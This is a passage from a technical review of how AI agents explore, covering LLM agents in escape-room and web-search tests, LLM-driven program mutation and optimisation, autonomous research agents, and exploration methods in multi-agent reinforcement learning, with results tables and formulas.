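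The model's initial guesses were still useful. When Bae and colleagues replaced the method with a random choice among unexplored places, the success rate was 74.6%. Following the initial guesses without updating them gave 82.8%, and the full method gave 87.4%. The initial guesses therefore accounted for nearly two-thirds of the improvement over random search. Updating the guesses but always choosing the most likely place cut the average search from 14.5 steps to 11.7 without raising the success rate.

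The method needs extra calls to the model at every step and assumes that nobody moves the object during the search. Smaller models also often make unreliable predictions.

### Changing the tool but not the approach

An agent can also vary its actions a great deal while keeping to one approach. To measure this, *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) introduces MUTATE, a test with ten text-based, escape-room-style scenarios in which the agent moves between places, collects and combines tools, and uses them on objects. Each goal has several solutions that work in different ways, and each solution is a separate region of the search space. To deal with a beehive, for example, the agent can put on protective clothing and remove the nest, calm the bees with newspaper smoke, call an expert whose number is on a flyer, or lure the swarm to a tree.

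The agent gets four attempts at each scenario and may not reuse a solution that has worked. The score is the share of 56 predefined solutions that the agent finds across all attempts, so it directly measures coverage, but it excludes any valid solution that Park and colleagues had not thought of.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest of the eight models, at 53.6%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 48.2%. Four graduate students averaged 79.9%. This comparison is rough because the students all came from Park and colleagues' lab or neighbouring groups, and because they could remember earlier failures, whereas the agents saw only their last ten steps. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since the test appeared in May 2026.

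Park and colleagues found that all eight models show what they call mechanism shift failure. When one way of solving a problem is blocked, the model switches to another tool but uses it for the same purpose. In one scenario, the agent has to get past a rusty gate into a basement. Partway through its fourth attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had tried a metal pipe, a dolly and a coin on the gate. It noted that detergent could loosen the latch, but it was no longer allowed to use that solution. It then tried a rolling basket, and then proposed putting detergent on the metal pipe.

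Claude considered five different objects, but every proposal was a way to force or lubricate the same gate. One solution was to use the dolly to move a laundry machine instead. In four attempts, Claude found neither this solution nor the one that required working out a passcode. A diversity measure that counted tools would rate this search as varied, even though it stayed in one region.

GPT-5.4 showed a narrower kind of persistence in a scenario about a safe. It assumed that a number on a sticky note was the safe's code and entered three versions of it, but the number was a clue for a different object. Feedback showed that each code was wrong, yet the model kept adjusting the code when it should have questioned whether the clue was for the safe.

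MUTATE does not isolate training as the cause, because Park and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after a particular kind of training. Their remedy, ReDNA, suggests that the agent's instructions and working memory matter as well. It keeps a list of failed actions for each object. After repeated failures on one object, the model proposes two to four ideas from the scene and the available tools, without considering the goal or the failures. It then considers both when choosing among the ideas. The published algorithm performs both steps in a single call to the model, so it is unclear how much the goal still influences the proposals.

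With ReDNA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 73.2% of the solutions and GPT-5.4 found 67.9%. Park and colleagues also ran the test three times with some randomness in the sampling, and ReDNA raised Claude's average from 50.0% to 61.3% and GPT-5.4's from 47.0% to 64.9%. The weights did not change, so the models could already produce solutions that the standard agent had missed. In an experiment with GPT-5.4, the list of failures alone produced about half of the gain. Longer searches may explain some of the rest, because GPT-5.4 averaged 40 steps per attempt with ReDNA and 26 without it.

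### Parallel web searches that start with the same query

When several copies of an agent search the web for the same answer, their first queries can determine whether they find different evidence. In *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026) ran four copies on each question. The copies could not see each other's work, and each had up to eight turns to search or answer. They often started with nearly the same query and retrieved many of the same documents, which then influenced their later queries. Murali and colleagues call this anchor collapse.

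They measured the difference between two queries with the Jaccard distance. If A and B are the sets of words in the two queries, the distance is

d(A, B) = 1 − (number of words in both) / (number of words in either)

One thread searched for "total number of articles published by Nature in 2020", and another searched for the same phrase without "total". The queries share eight of nine words, so their distance is 1/9, or about 0.11. In ordinary parallel search with Qwen3-8B, the average distance between first queries was typically around 0.2.

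In one case, the four threads were given a news article and had to find the NASA award that had funded a particular researcher's work. Each thread put the article's author, its date, the website and the researcher's name into a single query. All four retrieved the same wrong award number, from a different paper, and gave it as their answer. A user might have trusted the result because the threads agreed, but they agreed because they shared a query, so the agreement was not independent confirmation.

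Murali and colleagues found a similar pattern across GAIA, a set of questions for testing AI assistants. When all four threads failed, their first queries tended to be more alike and their documents overlapped more. This correlation could have another explanation, since a difficult question might lead to both similar queries and wrong answers. They therefore changed the first queries and left the rest of the agent as it was. Their method, DivInit, has four steps:

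1. In a single call, the model writes 16 queries, each aimed at a different part of the question.
2. A program calculates the distance between every pair and selects the two queries that are furthest apart.
3. The program adds the query whose distance to the nearest selected query is largest, and repeats this until it has selected four.
4. Each thread starts with one of the four queries and then searches as usual.

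If S is the set of queries selected so far, step 3 picks the remaining query c with the largest value of

min d(c, s), taken over all s in S

Suppose one candidate has distances of 0.9 and 0.3 from the two selected queries, and another has distances of 0.6 and 0.5. The program picks the second candidate because its nearest selected query is 0.5 away, while the first candidate's is only 0.3 away. This prevents the program from choosing a query that is far from one selected query but almost a copy of another.

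DivInit does not need more computation overall. Four ordinary threads with eight turns each make 32 calls to the model, while DivInit makes one call for the list and 28 for the remaining turns, although the call for the list has a longer output. These are the pass@4 scores in percent, with each thread counted as one attempt:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, standard | Qwen3-8B, DivInit | Gemma3-12B, standard | Gemma3-12B, DivInit |
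|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 59.1 |
| MuSiQue | 23.9 | 29.7 | 31.6 | 36.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 46.3 | 55.1 | 52.0 | 53.9 |
| Bamboogle | 47.7 | 57.6 | 55.7 | 64.3 |
| FRAMES | 24.8 | 30.8 | 31.0 | 37.5 |
| GAIA | 26.0 | 30.2 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.0 | 14.1 | 12.7 | 14.8 |
| WebWalker | 41.6 | 46.8 | 38.0 | 45.2 |

On the first five benchmarks, agents searched a copy of Wikipedia for answers that require several linked facts. Qwen3-8B gained 7.4 points on average, while the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, gained only 2.8 and may have been too weak to use the varied queries. Google's Gemma3-12B gained 5.2 points on average. Gemma3-4B gained 6.0 but lost about one point on MuSiQue. Murali and colleagues report that the gain grows with model size, but this holds only for the Qwen models, since the larger Gemma model gained less than the smaller one.

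Ordinary search improved as Murali and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, but it levelled off below DivInit. Varying the queries in later turns as well brought no clear further benefit, and threads that started far apart tended to stay apart.

The selection step seems to matter more than the list itself. On GAIA, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2 with four queries picked at random from the list and 34.0 with the four most spread-out ones. The exact size of this effect is uncertain, because the same method scored 30.2 in the main results and GAIA has only 103 questions, so each question is worth about a point.

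DivInit changes only how the threads start, so the experiment is good evidence that similar first queries cause some of the joint misses. It does not show why the queries are similar. Training may make one phrasing much more likely than the others, but every thread also receives the same question and instructions, and Murali and colleagues did not vary the training. They tested only search agents, so it is still unknown how much varied starting points help with other work, such as AI research.

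A user also needs one answer, and a majority vote among the four threads may not pick the correct one. On a question about a song sung by a cartoon rooster, two DivInit threads named the right composer and the other two each named someone else. On a question about articles in *Nature*, only one of the four threads was right.

Murali and colleagues also tested AggAgent, a system that uses a language model to combine the threads' work into one answer. For Qwen3-8B on the five Wikipedia benchmarks, DivInit raised average pass@4 from about 39% to 46%. It raised the combined answer's average accuracy from about 31% to 35%, only about half as large a gain. Murali and colleagues leave closing this gap as an open problem.

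Sometimes a thread finds the right document and still gives the wrong answer. One question asked for the name of a location exactly as it appears in a heading of a *Doctor Who* script. Three of the four DivInit threads retrieved the script with the correct heading, "THE CASTLE". Two of them answered with the episode's title, and the third wrote "The Castle", which was marked wrong because the capitalization didn't match.

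## A language model that repeatedly rewrites programs

An evolutionary program search repeatedly changes existing programs, a step called mutation, and keeps the versions that score best, a step called selection. Developers now often use a language model for mutation because it can make coherent changes to code that random edits would break. When the surviving programs all look alike, it is hard to tell whether selection narrowed the search or the model tended to propose similar programs. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, therefore removed selection. A language model rewrote a program, and each new version became the input for the next rewrite regardless of its quality. Each chain ran for 300 accepted rewrites.

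### Programs and their skeletons

The programs are written in a small language made for controlling an agent on a grid. The agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. It can check whether the square ahead, to the left or to the right is empty or contains a wall, a hazard or a resource. A program combines these actions and checks using AND, OR, NOT, IF, WHILE and PROGN, which runs two instructions in order. In an example from Gurkan and colleagues, PROGN first runs `IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)`, which makes the agent turn left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise move forward. It then runs `WHILE(NOT(IS_RESOURCE(FORWARD)), TURN_RIGHT)`, which keeps the agent turning right until it faces a resource.

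To get the program's skeleton, Gurkan and colleagues replace each action, direction, check and logical operator with a general label:

`PROGN(IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION), WHILE(BOOL(PRED(DIR)), ACTION))`

Changing TURN_LEFT to TURN_RIGHT gives a new program with the same skeleton, but adding a second IF changes the skeleton. Each skeleton therefore roughly represents a region of the search space.

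At each step, the model received the rules of the language, the current program and a one-line instruction to change it. If the result was invalid, the software sent the model an error message and a request for a correction. The model did not see earlier programs, so it could not detect when it had returned to one. Apart from the error messages, this was a closed loop, in which a model's only new input is its own output.

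For comparison, Gurkan and colleagues ran the same chains with random subtree mutation, an older method that replaces a random part of the program, and everything nested inside it, with randomly generated code. They limited nesting to four levels to keep the programs from growing without bound.

### Few structures in 300 rewrites

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. Random mutation visited about 143 skeletons per chain. Gurkan and colleagues report a median of about 10 for the language model, but the counts in their full table give 7. In 87% of its chains, the model visited fewer than 20 skeletons, so over 93% of the rewrites in those chains had a structure already visited. Most of the variation came from swapping actions, directions or checks within a few templates.

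The random chains show that the language contains enough structures for a much wider search. However, random mutation can replace most of a program at once, whereas many of the 50 instructions called for small changes. This difference in step size probably explains part of the gap but not the repetition, since 300 small changes could still add up to a very different program.

The wording of the instruction had a large effect. Gurkan and colleagues chose four instructions and ran 30 chains with each, all from the same starting program. These are the average numbers of distinct programs and skeletons per chain:

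| Instruction | Programs | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

With the first instruction, the model explored about as widely as random mutation. The averages over 30 chains are far apart and fairly precise, so this result was not luck. But the effect of an instruction's wording is hard to predict. Starting from the smallest program, a request for a version "with structural changes" led to 124 programs, while a request for "a change to the existing structure" led to only 28. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that developers test their instructions in chains without selection before relying on them.

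Many chains also fell into short cycles. In one that Gurkan and colleagues illustrate, the model went through a series of different programs and then alternated between the same two for most of the 300 steps. This can happen because the next program depends only on the current one. If the model turns program A into program B with probability 0.99, and B back into A with the same probability, the chain takes 100 steps on average to leave the pair. Some chains eventually jumped to a different group of programs and got stuck again. Giving the model a record of earlier programs might help, as a list of failed actions helped the agents in the escape-room test, but Gurkan and colleagues did not try this.

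Gurkan and colleagues also tested seven models with the same four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 different programs, all with one skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301, counting the starting program, so every rewrite was new. Its chains had up to 225 skeletons, more than the average for random mutation, and it kept producing new programs even with the instructions that had made Gemini repeat itself. Reasoning increased variety for both models that they tested with and without it. But they ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Some models also needed many corrections to produce valid code, which may have added variety.

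These results come from one toy language, and models may behave differently in languages that are common in their training data. The analysis also covers only program structure. Two programs with the same skeleton can behave very differently, for example if one turns towards a hazard and the other turns away.

### When a narrow search finds better solutions

Gurkan and colleagues did not score the programs, so their experiment does not show whether the missing variety would have been useful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied searches that select for quality in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026). They ran 15 language models on eight tasks, two from each of four types: planning short routes through 30 or 60 cities, writing instructions for another language model, finding formulas that fit data, and designing rules for packing items into bins. In each of 30 rounds, a model received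 a few of the best solutions so far, with their scores, and tried to improve on them. All models started from the same solutions.

Zhang and colleagues measured a solution's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier solution:

novelty(a) = min D(a, b), taken over all earlier solutions b

How the distance D is measured depends on the task. For routes, it is the share of a route's links between cities that the other route lacks. A 30-city route that has 27 of its 30 links in common with the most similar earlier route is at a distance of 0.1. For formulas and packing rules, D measures how much their outputs differ on the same inputs, and for instructions it measures how much their embeddings differ. Zhang and colleagues then rescaled the values to compare them across tasks.

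Across 119 combinations of model and task, a model's average novelty explained only 0.1% of the variation in final scores. The model's score without any search explained 10%, and the rate at which it improved on the best solution so far explained 20%. The last result is partly true by definition, because a search can only raise its best score through such improvements.

Models that made larger changes to the solutions they received tended to finish with lower scores. This disadvantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues accounted for how often a new solution was better than the ones it came from. Large changes therefore seem to lower scores because they are less likely to be improvements.

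The stronger models also concentrated their search over time. On the 60-city task, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B had similar scores without search. Zhang and colleagues mapped the routes so that similar ones lay close together. Gemini's routes gradually clustered and kept getting shorter, while Mistral's stayed scattered and improved little.

To measure concentration, Zhang and colleagues calculated a spatial entropy for each round. If gᵢ is the density of solutions around solution i, and qᵢ is gᵢ divided by the sum of all the densities, then

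spatial entropy = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ

They interpret a low value as a concentrated search. But if the sum covers only the solutions from one round, as their description suggests, this interpretation is doubtful, because a low value would then mean that the solutions are unevenly spread, not that they are close together. Ten identical solutions all have the same density around them, and so do ten solutions that are far apart, so both sets get the maximum value of ln 10, or about 2.30. Nine identical solutions and one distant one get a lower value, about 2.24.

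This matters because the finding on when novelty helps depends on spatial entropy. Zhang and colleagues used data from 3,570 rounds to estimate how novelty relates to the chance of a new best solution. With every quantity measured in standard deviations from its average, the estimated effect of novelty is

0.070 − 0.090 × spatial entropy

When spatial entropy is one standard deviation below average, more novelty goes with more new best solutions (0.16). When it is one standard deviation above average, the association is close to zero (−0.02). Zhang and colleagues conclude that novelty helps when the search stays close to good solutions. This is plausible and fits the results on the size of changes, but the effect is small and the entropy measure is weak support for it.

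In a more direct test, the researchers replaced some of a strong model's proposals with those of a model that scored similarly without search but improved solutions less often. On the 60-city and bin-packing tasks, results got steadily worse as the weaker model's share of proposals grew. The test shows that adding a second model to a search can make it worse, but it does not isolate the effect of local refinement, because the two models also differ in other ways.

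The search design probably favoured refinement. New solutions always built on the top fifth of existing ones, so an unusual idea with a poor first score had little chance to develop. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are also several generations old.

### Did two research agents search architectures or tune settings?

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analysed a much longer search. Over 27 days, two agents based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 10,469 experiments to find a system that recognises collisions in dashcam videos. The agents could combine six backbones (pretrained networks that turn video frames into numbers), five encoders (which process how those numbers change over time) and four ways of summarising the result, giving 120 architectures. Three ways of measuring errors in training and 300 combinations of other training settings give a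 total of 108,000 configurations, not counting continuous settings such as the learning rate.

The agents searched architectures, trying backbones made for still images for about ten days before testing V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video. They shifted much of their work to it as the results came in, and by the end it accounted for 52.6% of the experiments and all of the 100 best. The agents also proposed combining three backbones, which was not among the original options, but the best version only came tenth.

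The agents' search was still narrow, reaching only 2.4% of the 108,000 configurations. Some of its variety came from the instructions, which required diverse proposals. The agents had started to settle on V-JEPA 2 but began exploring again because of this requirement.

Li mainly argues that the choice of backbone and encoder explains 94% of the variation in scores. But this figure measures how much architecture affects scores, not how the agents spent their time. An agent could try a dozen architectures in the first few days, tune settings for the rest of the month and still produce a similar figure. The figure also falls to 50% when each architecture contributes the same number of experiments. Among the experiments with V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation. The choice of backbone mattered most, so the agents probably lost little by staying close to V-JEPA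 2 once they had found it.

It is less clear that the agents searched more efficiently than chance. Li reports that after 50 experiments the agents had reached an average precision of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.965 for random configurations. However, Li starts counting the agents' experiments after the last major software fault was repaired, when they could already draw on thousands of earlier results, while the random search started from nothing. The random search's best configurations also used V-JEPA 2, which a random choice among six backbones picks about one time in six. Both scores are higher than 0.9245, which Li gives as the best result of the entire search, and the paper does not explain the difference.

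Software faults affected about 8,975 experiments. For part of the search, the software ignored the agents' choice of error measure and always summarised the video in the same way. Experiments that differed only in these choices were therefore identical, and the list of configurations looked more diverse than the search was. People eventually fixed these faults after the agents failed to do so. The results also need independent confirmation, because Li is the only author and lists a contact email address containing the name of Orze, the software that ran the search.

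### Which tasks reward refinement and which need distant jumps

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) compares searches over both architecture and training settings with searches over training settings alone. In each run of about 100 experiments, an agent based on GPT-5.4 tried to improve a small language model. The score measures how well the model predicts text, and lower is better.

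On English text, the original model scored 1.153. Changing only the settings lowered this to 1.147, and changing the architecture as well lowered it to 1.123. Architecture therefore accounted for 81% of the improvement. On molecules written as short strings of characters, the agent did better when it could change only the settings, scoring 0.581 rather than 0.586. Wijaya's explanation is that the original architecture already suited these simple strings, so experiments with other architectures were wasted. The results for proteins were inconclusive, and there were only three to five runs of each kind.

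The agent settled on different architectures for the three types of data, but each scored at most 1% worse on the other two types. A search can therefore miss many regions with little loss in performance if they contain equally good solutions.

Narrow search did real harm in an experiment by Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*. They compared methods for tuning 14 settings of a small language model that started with a score of about 0.991. Lower scores are again better. The step size is the average distance between one proposal and the next, with each numerical setting scaled from 0 to 1:

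| Method | Step size | Runs that ran out of memory | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.06 | 1% | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 1.38 | 56% | 0.9873 |
| LLAMBO | 1.22 | 48% | 0.9862 |
| CMA-ES | 0.58 | 16% | 0.9785 |
| TPE | 0.41 | 11% | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with a language model | 0.34 | 15% | 0.9763 |

On its own, the language model, Qwen3.5-27B, took tiny steps, barely improved on the starting point and did worse than random search. LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict how well settings will work, took steps almost as large as random search's, but nearly half of its runs failed. The classical methods CMA-ES and TPE use earlier results to decide where to look next. CMA-ES does this by adjusting the centre, size and direction of its steps.

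The best approach took 30% of its proposals from the language model and the rest from CMA-ES. With Claude Opus 4.6, it reached 0.9739. When Qwen made 80% of the proposals, the score went back to 0.9902. The language model was useful for occasional suggestions based on its knowledge of such systems, but it was poor at directing the search. It did better when it could edit the program's code as well as the 14 settings. Claude Opus 4.6 alone reached 0.9770 this way, close to the best classical method.

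These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. Their strong models narrowed the search around solutions already shown to be good, whereas Qwen stayed near its starting point without evidence of whether better solutions lay further away.

Suppose refining the current approach with a small change has a 30% chance of adding one point, up to a limit of 20 points, while a jump to a distant approach has a 0.2% chance of finding one worth 50 points. Refinement is the better choice at first because it gains 0.3 points per attempt on average, while a jump gains only 0.1. After about 67 attempts, refinement reaches its limit and only a jump can still help. It would then take about 350 jumps to have an even chance of finding the better approach.

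Refinement therefore suits tasks where the search already has a sound approach and small changes often bring measurable gains, such as shortening a route, improving a packing rule or tuning a model whose architecture fits the data. A distant jump is necessary when the approach itself limits the result, as the still-image backbones did for collision detection. The English-text experiment lies between these cases because the agent needed to change the architecture but could do so one modification at a time, keeping each one that helped.

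When refinements stop helping, the current approach may have reached its limit, or the next improvement may just be hard to find. A search rarely has enough information to tell which is true. Some evolutionary systems avoid having to decide by keeping unusual candidates available in archives or separate populations while the rest of the search refines the best ones.

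## Reinforcement-learning teams that share one network

The language-model agents in the previous sections often made similar proposals, and shared training was one likely reason. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, designers often go further and run a whole team on one neural network, which is called parameter sharing. The agents are usually simulated robots or game characters that learn a task from scratch through rewards. At each step, the network takes an agent's observation and returns a probability for each possible action. This mapping is the agent's policy. Because the agents share a network, two agents that observe the same thing have the same action probabilities. Agents in different places can still act differently because they may observe different things.

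Designers share parameters mainly to speed up training. If four agents take 1,000 steps each, a shared network learns from all 4,000 steps, while separate networks learn from 1,000 each. A shared network also has fewer weights to train. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea to 1993. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) found that parameter sharing made learning more efficient when all agents had the same kinds of observations and actions.

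### Four agents and four doors

Suppose four agents share one network, and each may open one of four doors. They all see the same doors and choose at the same moment. If the network's policy is deterministic, all four open the same door. If it is random, they do best by choosing each door with probability 1/4. In 4! = 24 of the 4⁴ = 256 equally likely combinations of choices, every agent picks a different door, so the team opens all four doors 9.4% of the time. Each door stays closed with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, so the team opens 68% of the doors on average.

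The network can do better if each agent's input also includes the agent's number. It can then learn to send agent 1 to door 1, agent 2 to door 2, and so on.

| Shared policy | Average share of doors opened | Chance of opening all four |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 25% | 0% |
| Best random policy | 68% | 9.4% |
| With agent numbers | 100% | 100% |

If a prize is placed behind a random door, the first column also gives the team's chance of finding it. In a larger team, randomness still helps a great deal on average, but the agents almost never all choose different doors. With 16 agents and 16 doors, a random policy opens about 64% of the doors on average, compared with about 6% for a deterministic one, but its chance of opening all of them is about one in 880,000.

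*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem using a game that rewards agents only if they all make different choices. If two agents choose between two options and share a policy that picks the first with probability α, they choose differently with probability 2α(1 − α), which is at most one half. Agents with separate networks can learn to choose differently every time.

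Fu and colleagues also let the agents choose in turn, with each one seeing the earlier choices. In the four-player game, agents trained this way used all 24 successful combinations, while agents with separate networks settled on one. However, the agents have to communicate, and training takes longer, especially in games with many agents.

Giving agents their numbers is now a common remedy. For example, *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds them to a shared network so that the agents can develop different roles. But a network that could learn to use the numbers does not always do so. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, compared the options in two games, one that rewards different actions and one that rewards identical actions. These are the average scores, with 1 as the best possible:

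| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Identical actions | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Identical actions | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Identical actions | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

In the first game, the shared network scored one divided by the number of agents, which suggests that all agents chose the same action. Adding numbers helped, but the team still did much worse than a team with separate networks.

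Tessera and colleagues found that the agents' training updates conflicted. In the door example, an update that makes agent 1 more likely to open door 1 can make the others more likely to open it too, because their inputs are almost the same. The next agent's update may then push the same weights the other way. When they removed the observations and gave the network only the agent numbers, the conflict nearly disappeared and the scores rose. This helps diagnose the problem but isn't a general fix, because most tasks can't be solved without observations.

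### How a team can divide its exploration

Agents can also make the same choice because they share information. *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) studies agents that explore the same unknown environment in parallel and pool everything they observe. The agents use the pooled data to form a shared probability distribution over how the environment might work. If they all apply the same deterministic rule to this distribution, they all explore the same option.

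Dimakopoulou and Van Roy argue that efficient exploration by a team needs three properties:

- **Adaptivity:** agents use new information as soon as any of them has gathered it.
- **Commitment:** an agent keeps to its plan long enough to finish a test that takes several steps.
- **Diversity:** agents divide the things they could learn about among themselves.

The Parallel Chains problem tests diversity. Each agent chooses one of ten routes and cannot switch afterwards. Each route has five steps, and only the last gives a reward. The agents start at different times, so late starters can learn from those who have finished. At first, every route has an expected reward of 0, but the uncertainty grows slightly from route to route, with variances from 101 to 110.

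Agents often explore optimistically, treating each option as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. If that means two standard deviations above the mean, route 10 could yield up to 20.98 and route 9 up to 20.88. Because of this small difference, every agent takes route 10 until enough results have come in to reduce the uncertainty about it. In the simulations, it took 100,000 optimistic agents to match the average performance of 100 agents that used Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's method.

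Alternatively, each agent can draw a random possible environment from the shared distribution before every step and act as if it were real. The agents draw different environments, which gives the team diversity. On Parallel Chains, this worked as well as Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's method, because the agents could not leave a route once they had chosen it.

Redrawing at every step fails when agents can turn back. In the Bipolar Chain problem, an agent starts in the middle of a line of 100 positions. One end gives a reward of 100 and the other a penalty of 100, but the agents don't know which is which until one of them reaches an end. Each move carries a penalty of 1. An agent that redraws before every step may go left, then right, then left again without learning anything. If each move is equally likely to go left or right, an agent with 150 moves has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching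 either end. Optimistic agents did well here, even though they all went the same way, because a visit to one end reveals the value of both.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's method, seed sampling, keeps the randomness but draws it only once:

1. At the start, each agent draws its own random numbers, called its seed, and keeps them.
2. Before each action, the agent combines its seed with the latest shared distribution to get its own estimate of the environment.
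3. It works out the best plan for that estimate and takes the first action.
4. It adds the result to the shared data and goes back to step 2.

For rewards with independent normal distributions, agent k's estimate of an unknown reward at time t is

estimate = μₜ + σₜzₖ

where μₜ and σₜ are the current shared mean and standard deviation for that reward, and zₖ is the agent's seed for it, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

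Suppose the rewards on two routes each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Agent A's seeds are 1.2 and −0.5, so it estimates the rewards at 12 and −5 and takes the first route. Agent B's seeds are −0.3 and 0.8, so it estimates them at −3 and 8 and plans to take the second. If the team then learns that the first route's reward is about 15, with a standard deviation of 1, B's estimate for that route rises to 14.7, and B switches to it if it hasn't set off yet. Without this news, B would have kept the same estimates and the same plan.

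In a harder test, 10,000 agents looked for the best ten-step route through a random network of 100 points. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy measured regret, the reward that agents lose by not taking the best route. Compared with seed sampling, regret was 49.9% higher with optimism and 191% higher with redrawing at every step, so commitment mattered more than diversity in this test.

Seeds do not guarantee that agents split up. If four agents know nothing about the four doors and choose at the same moment, independent seeds make each agent equally likely to pick any door. The team then opens 68% of the doors on average, the same as with the best random shared policy. Seed sampling does better when testing an option takes several steps or when some agents can learn from others' results. It also doesn't require a designer to know the options in advance and assign them.

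Later work supports the approach but describes its limits. In *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents had to balance a pole on a moving cart. As the team grew, seed sampling soon reached a high reward within 20 seconds of learning, while methods that lacked one of the three properties improved much more slowly or not at all. *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025) studies a related method that also uses random estimates. It proves a worst-case bound on regret per agent that falls in proportion to 1/√N for N agents, so a hundred times as many agents would cut the bound to a tenth. However, *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that seed sampling assumes all agents face the same environment. This may not hold if, for example, each agent serves a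 different user.

### Rewarding behaviour that identifies the agent

Seed sampling varies how agents explore while they are still uncertain. Some tasks also need lasting differences, such as one football player who passes while another runs towards the goal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore reward agents for behaviour that reveals which of them produced it. Their measure is the mutual information between an agent's identity and its trajectory τ, the sequence of its observations and actions:

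I(τ; identity) = H(τ) − H(τ | identity)

H(τ) is the entropy of trajectories across the whole team, and H(τ | identity) is the average entropy once the agent is known. If each of the four agents always opens its own door, the team's choices have an entropy of 2 bits, but each agent's choice is certain, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If all four always open the same door, the mutual information is zero. It is also zero if every agent chooses at random, because the door chosen gives no information about which agent chose it, so the measure rewards a stable division of work rather than randomness.

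Li and colleagues can't calculate this quantity exactly in complex games, so they approximate it with an extra reward that is higher when an agent's actions and next observations are more typical of that agent than of the team as a whole.

An agent also needs a way to act differently from the others. In this method, the network estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and Li and colleagues split the estimate into two parts:

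Qᵢ = Q_shared + Q_individual,i

All agents train the shared part, and each agent has its own individual part. A second network combines the agents' estimates into one for the team, Q_team. Training minimises

(r + βr_identity + γ max Q_team,next − Q_team)² + λ Σ |Q_individual,i|

The squared term makes the team's estimate match the reward the team receives now plus the best it can expect from the next step. Here r is the task reward, r_identity is the extra reward, which is the only term that directly encourages the agents to differ, β is the weight of that extra reward, and γ discounts future rewards. The last term penalises large individual parts, so agents differ only where it helps. Without this penalty, they might differ too much to cooperate.

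Li and colleagues first tested this in a game called Pac-Men. Four agents start in a central room and collect dots from four outer rooms, which they reach through corridors of different lengths. The agents learned to go to different rooms. Their individual parts had more influence in the central room and the corridors, where the agents had to separate, and less in the outer rooms, where they all did the same job.

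The method also outperformed the four alternatives in three scenarios from a football simulator and on four very hard battle maps from the game StarCraft II. On one map, where six units faced 24 enemies, one unit lured most of the enemies away while the rest attacked those that remained. On two easier maps, the method did about as well as the alternatives, possibly because these maps reward uniform behaviour. More diversity did not always help. When Li and colleagues let agents differ more by removing the penalty on individual parts, performance in one football scenario fell to about the level of a rival exploration method.

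Fu and colleagues later questioned how much this design contributed to the football results. They tested two simpler methods that didn't reward diversity, one with separate networks and one with a shared network and agent numbers. At least one of them beat Li and colleagues' method in five of six scenarios. In a hard counterattack scenario, the better of the two won 68% of the time, compared with 35% for Li and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues' method was clearly better only in a two-player passing scenario, at 87% to 53%.

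The simpler methods also used a different learning algorithm, which adjusts action probabilities directly instead of combining the agents' value estimates. Fu and colleagues proved that a common way of combining such estimates cannot represent the two-agent version of the door problem, even with separate networks. The comparison therefore shows that teams can often succeed at football without rewarding identity, but not that rewarding it is useless.

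### Fixing how much agents differ

Any reward for diversity changes the agents' objective, and a designer can't be sure how much diversity it will produce. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave the task reward unchanged and directly set how much the agents' behavior differs. Their method, DiCo, is for continuous actions, such as how much force a robot uses to move.

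They measure difference with System Neural Diversity (SND). For each observation, they calculate the distance between two agents' action distributions, then average this over all observations and all pairs of agents. If every agent always behaves identically, SND is zero. DiCo then gives agent i the policy

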